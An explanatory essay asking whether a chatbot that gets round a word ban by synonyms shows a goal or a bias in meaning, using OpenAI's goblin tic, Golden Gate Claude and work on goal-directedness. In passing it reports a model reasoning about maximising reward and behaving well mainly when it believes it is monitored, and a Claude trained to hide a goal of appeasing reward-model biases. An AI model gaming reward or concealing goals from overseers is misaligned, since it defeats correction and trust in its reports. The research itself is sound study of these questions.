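# Banned words as a test of whether a chatbot is pursuing a topic, and why a bias in meaning weakens it

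## What does banning a word test?

A word ban blocks listed words in a chatbot's output. Developers and users impose bans to get rid of verbal habits, but a ban can also serve as an informal experiment. When a chatbot keeps bringing up one topic, someone bans the word for it and watches whether the topic comes back. It may return as a synonym, an analogy or a paraphrase. A bias toward the topic's meaning would produce this result without any goal, even though it looks as though the chatbot were pursuing the topic and had found another way to it.

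### The goblin habit

OpenAI's GPT-5 series is a well-documented case of a recurring topic. Starting with GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, the models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. The Indian Express article *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports one user's complaint that GPT-5.5 could not stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the models' training.

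The inquiry began when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so both words could still have been rare. OpenAI was not especially alarmed by the level at the time.

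Mentions of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" option used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to make it a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

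The cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a scoring system, called a reward, rates a model's outputs and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Investigators compared its scores for outputs on the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs with these words.

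OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of the words without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer, which a feedback loop can strengthen: some rewarded outputs contained the words, developers reused model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation), and the model then produced the words more readily. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

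Experiments on smaller models make this kind of leakage plausible, though not inevitable. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on replies that all mentioned a goblin, under one fixed system prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its replies under that prompt and in 50.5%, on average, under other prompts. When the training prompt was a line adapted from the Nerdy personality, the habit was largely confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. How far a habit spreads therefore depends on the system prompt used in training, and also on earlier training. When a first round of goblin training used no system prompt, the habit spread widely after a second round under a narrower prompt.

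The GPT-5 habit also involved more than one word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Gizmodo found the instruction in a document that OpenAI had posted on GitHub, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they are plainly relevant to the user's query.

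The list of tic words and the wording of the instruction suggest but do not establish a bias towards a kind of thing. A separate habit for each of the six words would have produced the same list, and "frog" was not a tic word, so any wider bias did not cover creatures evenly. OpenAI could have checked directly by blocking the six words and counting mentions of unlisted creatures, such as imps or hedgehogs, but it published no such count. It also published no test of whether the model mentioned goblins in order to get users talking about them or to affect users in some other way.

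### How a model produces a word

A language model writes in tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. The same word can correspond to different tokens depending on its capitalization and spacing. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the example of "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front, which may be three separate tokens.

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z_i*) divided by the sum of exp(*z_j*) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the score. The software usually draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. At this level the goblin habit is a raised probability for certain tokens in places that do not call for them. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li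 and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and the goblin habit fits that definition.

To get from the incoming text to the scores, the model computes internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had extracted millions of recurring patterns from the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched recognisable concepts. One pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese or Russian text and also in a photograph. Patterns for related things were close together by a measure based on shared neurons. Those for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* were near the one for the bridge. A model can therefore represent something like a topic in a way that does not depend on any one word for it.

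In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, researchers strengthened one such pattern, the one for the bridge, and let the public talk to the result for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. The researchers had changed only the strength of that internal pattern, without new instructions or further training, and the bridge came up in most answers, in whatever form the question allowed.

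### Two ways to ban a word

The simpler way to ban a word is to instruct the model not to use it, as the line in Codex's prompt does. The instruction is more text for the model to process, and it shifts the probabilities of everything the model writes next. Its effect can be broader than its wording, since a model told to avoid goblins may also avoid trolls. It can also be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted 100% of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced acceptance to 26.2%, whereas the model without that training accepted none under the same prompt. They also tested their goblin models with the Codex line, as one of the "other" prompts, but the paper gives only averages across prompts, so the effect of that line alone is unknown. The refusal figures show that a trained tendency can partly survive an explicit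 instruction against it, so a few goblins after an instruction don't prove that the model is defying it.

The other way is to ban the word at decoding time, when the software picks the next token. Programmers can assign a bias to chosen tokens, and the software adds it to the model's scores for those tokens just before the draw, according to OpenAI's reference page *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*. A bias of −100 multiplies a token's weight in the formula above by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In practice this removes the token, and its probability is spread over the remaining tokens.

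This kind of ban doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but it blocks only the exact forms listed. In a worked example, OpenAI blocks "time" after "Once upon a", which takes two entries, one for the word with a leading space and one without. The model continues with "midnight dreary". In a second example, a recipe generator that can no longer produce "pot" may write "saucepan".

If a recipe generator writes "saucepan" after a synonym is banned, it does so because the recipe needs something to cook in, not because it is pursuing cookware or has an unusual bias towards it. A single synonym after a ban is therefore very weak evidence of either. It is more informative to measure how often the topic appears, in any wording, across prompts that give no reason to raise it, and to compare that rate with the rate in a similar model that lacks the habit.

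The two methods also give the model different information. An instruction adds to the text the fact that someone does not want goblins, whereas a decoding-time ban adds nothing, and its only trace is that the text continues differently than it otherwise would have. The Codex line is also broader than a word ban, because its final clause covers a whole subject in any wording. This broader kind of ban is a semantic block, and a model that obeyed it fully could not switch to synonyms.

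### Three explanations

Suppose a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins, and someone bans only the word "goblin". The habit has at least three possible explanations, and their predictions about the effect of the ban partly differ.

The narrowest possible cause of the habit is a *word-level prior*, a raised tendency to produce one particular word, tied to its form and not its meaning. If this is the cause, banning the word should mostly end the habit. The chatbot would call a software bug a bug, and it would mention other creatures no more often than a model that never had the habit. A decoding-time ban makes the result slightly harder to interpret, because the model may already have written "a mischievous little" and need a noun to finish the phrase. "Gremlin" is a likely candidate even if "goblin" was the only word the model had been unusually likely to produce.

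A *concept-level prior* is a raised tendency to produce anything close in meaning to a topic, whatever the wording. If "goblin" is banned, this predicts more mentions of gremlins and trolls, and perhaps descriptions such as "small green troublemakers who live under the floorboards". The bias was already making all of these expressions more likely before the ban, so it can explain them without the chatbot choosing a way around the ban, even though that is how it looks to a reader. Golden Gate Claude is an example of a model with this kind of bias.

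*Adaptive pursuit* means choosing what to say because it is likely to bring about an outcome, and changing approach when that fails. How a chatbot doing this would respond to a ban on the word "goblin" depends on the outcome it is pursuing. If it were trying to keep a user thinking about goblins, it would turn to synonyms and hints, but a chatbot that only had a bias toward the concept of goblins would do much the same. If it mentioned goblins to charm users, it might drop creatures altogether and try puns.

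Models do sometimes write towards an end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, settled on the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the model completed the rhyme another way, with a line ending in "habit". But this is evidence of planning only a few words ahead, which falls far short of showing that a chatbot is trying to change what a user thinks about.

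If the topic returns after the ban, a purely word-level prior looks much less likely. Either a concept-level prior or pursuit of the topic could make it return, so its return doesn't show which is the cause. If the topic doesn't return, that counts against a broad bias towards creatures, but the chatbot may be pursuing some other outcome and have changed its method.

### Reward as cause and goal as cause

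Discussions of the goblins often confuse whether training rewarded the behaviour with whether the model now chooses its words in order to reach an outcome. *The AI goblin problem*, a post by the vendor anyapi.ai, does this when it claims that the model was inserting goblins "on purpose" because it had learned that they raised its reward scores. OpenAI makes the confusion easier by describing model behaviour as the product of "many small incentives", because in ordinary speech an incentive is something a person knows about and responds to.

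Training with reward adjusts the numbers inside the network so that outputs like the highly scored ones become more probable. Afterwards the network produces those outputs whether or not anything is still scoring them, and it need not contain any representation of the score. In that case, reward causes the habit the way years of practice cause an accent. Training can also create a habit without reward, as when Zhao and colleagues gave their models a goblin habit by imitation alone.

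A goal is a different kind of cause. It operates at the time of speaking, through some internal estimate of what the words will bring about, so the behaviour should change when that estimate changes. OpenAI has reported a model that came much closer to this description, reasoning explicitly about maximizing reward and wanting to "pass". The company worried that good behaviour might depend mainly on a model's belief that it is being monitored, and so appear only when the model held that belief. Anthropic has studied a version of Claude deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to appease the biases of the models that score outputs in training. That version was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found internal patterns corresponding to it.

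The goblin record contains nothing comparable, and some of it is mild evidence of the opposite. A model that mentioned goblins to get reward would have had reason to do so under the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied, and little reason elsewhere, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in both settings. This evidence is weak because a reward-seeking model might have failed to tell the settings apart. OpenAI's audit is a good test of whether training rewarded creature words, but it was not designed to test whether GPT-5.5 ever mentioned a goblin in order to achieve something.

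## Why has finding another route been taken as a sign of a goal?

People tend to infer that a chatbot has a goal when it returns to a topic in other words after someone has banned the usual word. The evidence is *route-finding*, which means reaching the same topic by other wording or other moves when one way is blocked. People inferred goals from route-finding long before chatbots existed, and in many settings the inference is sound.

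### A fixed end and a varying path

William James gave the classic statement of this argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review reproduces. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never go around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. He keeps the same end and can change his path indefinitely, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it.

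James also compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, although moving a short way down to the rim would free them. A frog trapped there explores until it finds its way under the rim and up to the air. To get out, it has to swim down, away from the air it needs, and a simple upward pull could not make it do that.

Finding another route is strong evidence of a goal because a mechanism that can follow only one path fails when something blocks it. If the system still arrives, by a path it has not used before, luck is a poor explanation, and a worse one with each new kind of obstacle the system gets past. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, describes testing for this by putting the system in different situations and seeing whether its behaviour changes in ways that still lead to the supposed goal. An observer can run this test without knowing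 how the system works inside, which is convenient with chatbots because users cannot inspect the network and developers can interpret only parts of it.

### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-twentieth century, self-correcting machines such as thermostats and homing torpedoes led philosophers to look for an account of goals that covered both machines and animals without assuming a mind. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel settled on two marks of goal-directed behaviour, which *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates with everyday examples. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach the goal from different starting points or by different paths, as a student can get to a lecture from the dining hall or her dorm. *Persistence* is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. The sounds of passing whales may draw a homing torpedo aside, but it turns back towards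 its target ship once they have gone. Tugby's account of persistence includes taking another route when one is blocked, which is almost exactly what people look for in a chatbot after banning a word.

Nagel also gave a more formal definition. Suppose a system is in some state *G*, and one of its parts changes in a way that would take the system out of *G* if everything else stayed the same. The system is directed towards *G* if its other parts then change so as to keep it in *G* or bring it back. His example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys extract more water when it rises well above that level, and the muscles release more into the blood when it falls well below. Nagel considered a system more strongly directed if it can compensate for a wider range of changes.

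Lee and McShea devised measures of both marks, persistence and plasticity, and applied them to bacteria following a chemical gradient and a person following a heat gradient. They measure persistence as how much more likely than chance the subject is to move towards the goal after a disturbance. They correct for chance because something moving at random will sometimes approach the goal. They measure plasticity by how much longer the path becomes as the starting distance grows, compared with a direct route. They add that high scores do not by themselves show that a system has a goal.

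### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl has plasticity, because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and persistence, because it rolls back after a push. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Garson (2008), in *Function and Teleology*, gives two similar cases, a pendulum coming to rest and a stretched elastic solid returning to its shape. If plasticity and persistence were enough for a goal, almost any system that settles into an equilibrium would have one, which Garson calls the problem of vacuousness.

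Nagel tried to exclude such cases with a further condition, *orthogonality*. Within certain limits, each variable that governs the system must be able to take any value at a given moment, whatever values the others have at that moment. The marble fails this condition because, by the laws of mechanics, its distance from the bottom of the bowl determines the force on it. In a round bowl of radius *R*, a marble of weight *W* at a small distance *x* from the bottom is pushed back with a force of about *Wx/R*.

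The Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by controlling the flow of steam, passes the test. Its spinning arms spread farther apart as the engine speeds up, but only because an engineer has connected them to the engine. If the governor is disconnected, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure". One reason to agree is that Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, finds that each way of filling the gap fails:

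- If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its motion depends on gravity and also on the temperature, which changes the band's length.
- If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet passes.
- If the disturbance has to be independent of the correction, pendulums fail, but so does the blood system, whose corrections match the disturbances for as long as it works properly.

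Nagel answered the last difficulty by making an exception for matching that the system itself produces, as the governor does. But a bowl's structure also produces the matching, and smashing the bowl ends it just as disconnecting the governor does.

A language model has billions of parameters and is far more complicated than a marble, but that complexity does not turn a bias into a goal. Bedau rejects complexity as a criterion for having a goal. He imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with the band's length depending on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of the pendulum's motion are very indirect, but it still has no goal.

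Bedau suggests that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something. This helps little with a chatbot, because a habit can amuse users even if the model doesn't produce it for that reason. Okasha concludes instead that the same behaviour is consistent with many different goals, so it is better to look inside the system for a representation of the goal that helps cause the behaviour.

### A bias as a bowl

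A concept-level prior favors a topic, which a model can reach through many synonyms and paraphrases. Banning "goblin" rules out one of these routes and leaves the others open. Golden Gate Claude showed this kind of plasticity, reaching the same end from different starting points, when it got to the bridge from unrelated requests. With a word-level prior, only the word itself is favored, so banning it leaves the model with no particular alternative.

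The word ban doesn't test whether a chatbot will leave a topic in order to get back to it. One of James's bubbles will slide round a spoon held in its way because that route still leads up, but the jar traps it because the only way out leads down. Banning "goblin" is like holding out the spoon, because the chatbot can switch to "gremlin" without leaving the topic. A chatbot would be acting like the frog if it talked for a while about something unrelated because this would make goblins easier to bring up later.

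Even a real detour can wrongly suggest a goal. Okasha describes research on Portia spiders, which go round obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments indicate that the spiders follow a simple rule, choosing a direction at each moment according to whether they see horizontal lines, although they appear to scan the terrain and plan. We can also miss a real goal, since people who fail to reach one sometimes give up or change their minds.

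### Could a strong bias already be a goal?

Some theorists would accept the comparison with the bowl but deny that it counts against a goal. The biologist Daniel McShea has proposed a field theory, in which a goal-directed system consists of something moving within a larger structure, or field, that directs it. Lee and McShea give the examples of a bacterium in a chemical gradient and a person feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, where the shape of the wall is the field. A bowl guides a marble in much the same way. Tugby, citing McShea among others, raises the possibility of accepting that the marble is goal-directed, though less so than a homing missile, because it can correct itself only within the bowl.

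On this view, a strong concept-level prior may already be a goal, though a weak or simple one. But Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, place the guiding field outside the thing it guides, whereas a prior is inside the model. A field theorist could reply that the model surrounds the growing text and guides it from outside. Alternatively, the theorist could treat the whole chatbot as the agent. Babcock and McShea hold that the degree of agency depends on the number and depth of the fields inside an agent, so the prior might then count towards agency.

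Field theory has the advantage of not needing the distinction that Nagel failed to draw, but it makes "goal" a much weaker term. People worry about a chatbot with a goal because they expect it to try other methods when one fails, which nobody expects of a marble. If a bias is enough for a goal, showing that a chatbot has a goal no longer gives any reason to expect it to try other methods.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more sceptical objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well some formal model fits a system. One of their targets is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it maximizes some quantity. A chatbot with a strong bias towards creatures could score highly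 on this definition if the quantity were talk of creatures.

Their examples concern a mouse in a grid. If every move leads the mouse into a black hole, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the hole. If the mouse heads for a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. A chatbot that writes "gremlin" in place of "goblin" is ambiguous in the same way. It may be trying to talk about goblins or creatures, to sound playful or to amuse the user, or it may have no aim at all.

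Rajcic and Søgaard are also doubtful about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason not to assume that a goal has one recognisable form in the weights, but the networks were very simple, and researchers usually study a model's activations while it is working. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid towards a target square. They could recover the approximate positions of the model and the target from these activations. This shows that the model represented the target, which is part of what Okasha asks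 for, though a system can represent a place without trying to reach it.

### What depends on the answer

Even if field theorists are right about the word "goal" and Rajcic and Søgaard are right about measurement, a developer still has to predict what the chatbot will do next, and a concept-level prior and adaptive pursuit lead to different predictions. This is compatible with Rajcic and Søgaard's position, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools and recommend observing how systems behave under varying constraints.

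A chatbot trying to get a user to talk about goblins might ask what the user reads to the children at bedtime. That question is not close in meaning to goblins, so a bias towards the concept gives it little or no boost. A developer who thinks the cause is a bias can look for related words and descriptions, but that search could miss most of the behaviour if the cause is pursuit.

Failure should also change the behavior of a chatbot that is pursuing a topic, but not of one that is only biased toward it, because a bias doesn't aim at an outcome. If mentions of gremlins and trolls don't engage the user, a biased chatbot should keep producing them at about the same rate, except where the user's replies change the text that the model is continuing.

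A chatbot pursuing goblins as a topic should also ease off once the user is happily discussing them. The marble is a poor guide here because it comes to rest at the bottom, whereas mentioning a topic does not use up a bias towards it. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama's minimal requirements for genuinely goal-directed behaviour include that the system compensates for disturbances or finds alternative strategies, and that its action ends in a way that makes sense given the goal, for example by recognising success or coherently giving up. Devaluation tests rely on a similar idea, checking whether behaviour falls when its outcome is no longer worth having.

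A model can also have both a bias and a goal. In one version of Arghal and colleagues' grid, a locked door blocked the way to the target, and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that did not follow a shortest path, 75% went towards the key.

In another version, two equally short paths led to the target and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, whereas a model indifferent between the paths would do so at most about half the time. It reached the target in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key. The model therefore usually completed its task, but it was also drawn to keys that didn't help it do so. A chatbot could likewise be trying to please its user and also have a bias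 towards goblins that is unrelated to pleasing them.

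## How does a bias in meaning get round a word ban without a goal?

A bias towards a concept makes related words unusually probable even before a word is banned. Banning the favourite word makes them more probable still, and the increase can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a ban

Consider a point in a reply where the model is about to name something, such as the cause of a software fault. Let *p*₀(*w*) be the probability that a similar model without the habit would give to the word *w* at that point. Let *s*(*w*) be the closeness in meaning between *w* and the topic, from 0 for an unrelated word to 1 for the topic's own name, and let *β* be the strength of the bias. A concept-level prior then gives *w* the probability

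*p*(*w*) = *p*₀(*w*) · exp(*β* · *s*(*w*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *p*₀(*w*) · exp(*β* · *s*(*w*)) over all words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to adding *β* · *s*(*w*) to the model's score for each word. A word-level prior fits the same formula if *s* is 1 for a single word and 0 for every other word, synonyms included.

Suppose that a decoding-time ban removes words with a total probability of *P*(banned). Each surviving word now has the probability

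*p*(*w*) / (1 − *P*(banned)).

Every surviving word grows by the same factor. "Gremlin" therefore keeps whatever advantage the bias gave it over an ordinary word such as "typo".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the bias would give a probability of 1% each to "goblin", "gremlin", "imp" and "troll", and 96% to everything else. If *β* is about 4.1 and the four words' closeness to the topic is 1, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.51, the bias multiplies their weights by about 60, 24, 12 and 8. Their probabilities become 30%, 12%, 6% and 4%, leaving 48% for everything else. Banning "goblin" then raises the combined probability of the other three words from 22% to 0.22/0.70, or about 31%.

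A model with a word-level prior might also produce "goblin" 30% of the time. It would produce one of the other three creatures about 2% of the time, roughly as often as it would without any bias. Banning "goblin" raises this to 0.02/0.70, or about 3%.

| | Concept-level prior, before the ban | After | Word-level prior, before the ban | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goblin" | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
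| "gremlin", "imp" and "troll" together | 22% | 31% | 2% | 3% |
| everything else | 48% | 69% | 68% | 97% |

A developer who counts only the word "goblin" sees the ban succeed completely in both models. But the combined count for all four creatures falls by about 40% under the concept-level prior and about 90% under the word-level prior.

The gap is easier to notice over a whole reply. If a reply has five independent points where a creature might appear, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.686⁵, or about 85%, with the concept-level prior, against about 13% with the word-level prior. In real text these points are not independent, since a second gremlin is more likely once the text contains one. This raises the number of creatures in a reply but doesn't change the chance of a first one.

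### What the reader sees

Nothing in the formula refers to an outcome, yet the output can look a lot like a search for a way through.

Suppose the developer then bans "gremlin" too. In the example, "imp" and "troll" now share 0.10/0.58, or about 17%. If "imp" is banned as well, "troll" has 0.04/0.52, or about 8%. Across the successive bans, the total share of creature words falls from 52% to 31%, 17% and 8%, and the most likely creature word changes each time. Somebody reading the transcripts would see the model switch to a new word after each ban, even though the same fixed weights produced all four stages.

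In a decoding-time ban, the software removes "goblin" only after the model has computed its scores, so when "gremlin" first appears instead, the switch can't be a reaction to the ban. A goal might still explain why creature words already had high scores before the ban was applied.

The rescaling can also bring up words that nobody had seen before. *Antislop* (2025), which describes software for suppressing overused words, includes an example in which a model is about to write "Tapestry" with a probability of 0.99, while the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. An outright ban on "Tapestry" would divide the remaining probabilities by 0.01, raising "Mural" a hundredfold to 0.05. The user in this example has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving, so the meaning comes from the request and the model needs no unusual bias. The software instead uses a "soft ban", which allows a listed word when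 there is no good alternative.

A bias towards the concept of goblins acts at every step of the text, so it also favours related words such as "mischievous", "cave" and "little green". These can build up into a description, and nobody would think to ban them. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, relies on this when it blocks words and their inflected forms to force synonyms and roundabout descriptions. Earlier words also affect later ones. Once a reply mentions a cave and something small that steals spanners, goblins become more likely even for a model with no bias, and the bias adds to that. The reply can then read as if the model were leading up to the topic, although each step depended only on the words before it.

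The formula fits an instruction to avoid a word less well than a ban applied during decoding. An instruction can change *p*₀ and the effective strength of the bias, and the probabilities of the remaining words need not all rise by the same factor. The model may also still use the banned word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that the success of such an instruction depends on how probable the word was to begin with.

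### Does a real bias take this form?

The exponential may be more than a convenience. In a common simplified account of language models, the model turns the text into a list of numbers, and each word it could output has a list too. The model scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If someone adds *β* times a fixed list representing goblins to the text's list, this multiplies each word's weight by exp(*β* · *s*(*w*)), where *s*(*w*) is the match between the goblin list and the word's list. Adding such a list to a model's activations is a standard technique called *activation steering*.

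*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this account to argue that steering changes a model's prior probability for a concept, whereas examples in the prompt act as evidence for or against it. If this is right, steering with strength *m* should add the same amount, proportional to *m*, to the log-odds that the model behaves in line with the concept, whatever the prompt.

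The prediction was tested mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model was asked whether it would say statements typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's, while the steering and the number of examples in the prompt were varied. A formula that adds the two effects together predicted the model's answers on held-out data with an average correlation of 0.98 across five sets of questions.

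That supports treating a steered topic as a prior, within limits. The choice was between "yes" and "no", which is far simpler than choosing among thousands of words, and the relation no longer held when the steering was too strong. In some other models, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. The result also doesn't show that a habit acquired in training, like the goblins, has the same form as one created by steering. But the argument about bans depends only on a bias that makes several related expressions more likely at once, and a ban that doesn't cover all of them.

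### Copying the meaning without the words

A bias can attach to meaning rather than wording only if the model handles the two at least partly separately. Feucht, Todd and colleagues found such a separation in how models copy text (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025). They studied *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Researchers already knew that some heads copy text one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues found others that copy whole words as units of meaning.

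To find heads that carry whole words, the researchers used words that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the word began and inserted it into a run of the model whose input did not contain the word. If this made the second token, "ax", more probable, the head was probably carrying the whole word and not only its first token. The heads that scored highest on this test were mostly different from the ones that scored highest at copying random tokens.

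The team then disabled one group or the other by replacing the heads' outputs with average values. Each task gave the model a list of ten words and asked for a matching list. Llama-2-7B got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms without the word-copying heads, but could still copy exactly. Without the token-copying heads, it could no longer copy lists of nonsense, although it still managed translations and synonyms. It could copy ordinary English words with either group disabled, because the other group could still copy them. Two other models behaved similarly, and the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9B, were less clear.

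The result that bears most directly on word bans is that Llama-2-7B, with 32 token-copying heads disabled, paraphrased a literary sentence it was asked to copy. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. When Llama-3-8B was given the same treatment and asked to copy a short piece of Python code, it rewrote a loop as a one-line expression meant to do the same job.

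In these examples the damage removed the exact wording but left much of the meaning, which the model then expressed in other words. Although the model had the task of copying the sentence, it did not need to notice that one method had failed and look for another. The two routes operate side by side in an undamaged model, and the word-copying heads were already at work before anyone disabled the others. Feucht and colleagues compare this paraphrasing with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". Nobody would say that he was avoiding the word "canary", because he had lost the route from letters to sounds but could still get from the printed word to something close to its meaning.

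They also showed that the meaning these heads carry is not tied to one language. They took the heads' outputs from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". These experiments all concern copying text that is already in the prompt, and the paraphrases are selected examples that appeared when the team disabled about the right number of heads. They show that a model can keep a meaning while losing the words, but not that any particular verbal habit is stored as a meaning.

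### Golden Gate Claude under a ban

Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic made in May 2024 by strengthening one internal pattern, comes closer to a chatbot with a favourite topic. It was so preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge that it described itself as looking like it. This preoccupation didn't come from training towards an outcome, so if the model gets round a word ban, the bias is by far the simplest explanation.

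At least one user has tried a word ban. In a conversation posted as *golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024), the user asked the model to play a game in which it could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten replies. The model agreed. When the user asked how it was, it described low fog that had cleared and the marine winds that blow "through the bay area". When the user asked who it was, it mentioned "iconic San Francisco landmarks" and, in the next sentence, said it would try to leave out the "massive bridge". The user pointed out that it had lost.

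In a second round, the user asked the model where it was. It replied that it couldn't say, because that would involve discussing the iconic bridge, then mentioned a "bright orange color" and "churning fog", which it called hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. After losing that round too, it promised to describe only the surrounding scenery. Its next reply began with the Pacific coast, salty mist and cargo ships, and then the Golden Gate Bridge rose "majestically into the air". The model wrote that it clearly could not resist mentioning the bridge and might as well embrace it.

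A reader who didn't know how Anthropic had made the model could easily take this for pursuit, because the model hints at the topic when it can't use the name, returns to it after every correction, and describes itself as unable to resist. But the model's remarks about itself are poor evidence of what happened inside it. Earlier in the same conversation, it had denied that it kept mentioning the bridge and called the impression an illusion. Both the denial and the later admission are plausible continuations of a conversation in which someone complains about a bridge.

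The replies also show little sign of skill at staying on the topic without breaking the rules. A player who wanted to talk about the bridge without losing could have kept to fog and orange paint. In the last round, the model went from hints to the name within a single reply, as one would expect if each word about the coast made the next one more likely and nothing was stopping the model from breaking the rule.

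This is one conversation, and the set-up encouraged references to the bridge. The user named it repeatedly, made it the subject of the game and asked the model where it was. An unaltered Claude might also have hinted at the bridge in a game about not mentioning it, and there is no record of anyone trying the same game with one. The transcript shows that a model with a known concept-level bias can mention fog, orange paint and sea air when someone forbids the name, but not how often this happens.

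### A bias and a task pulling in different directions

The model kept agreeing to stop and then failed. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied a similar conflict under controlled conditions in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave models 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering their activations towards an unrelated topic. When steered towards human body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, started again and gave a much better answer, though the answer still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

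Restarts like this were rare. The model started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering, so the steering caused them.

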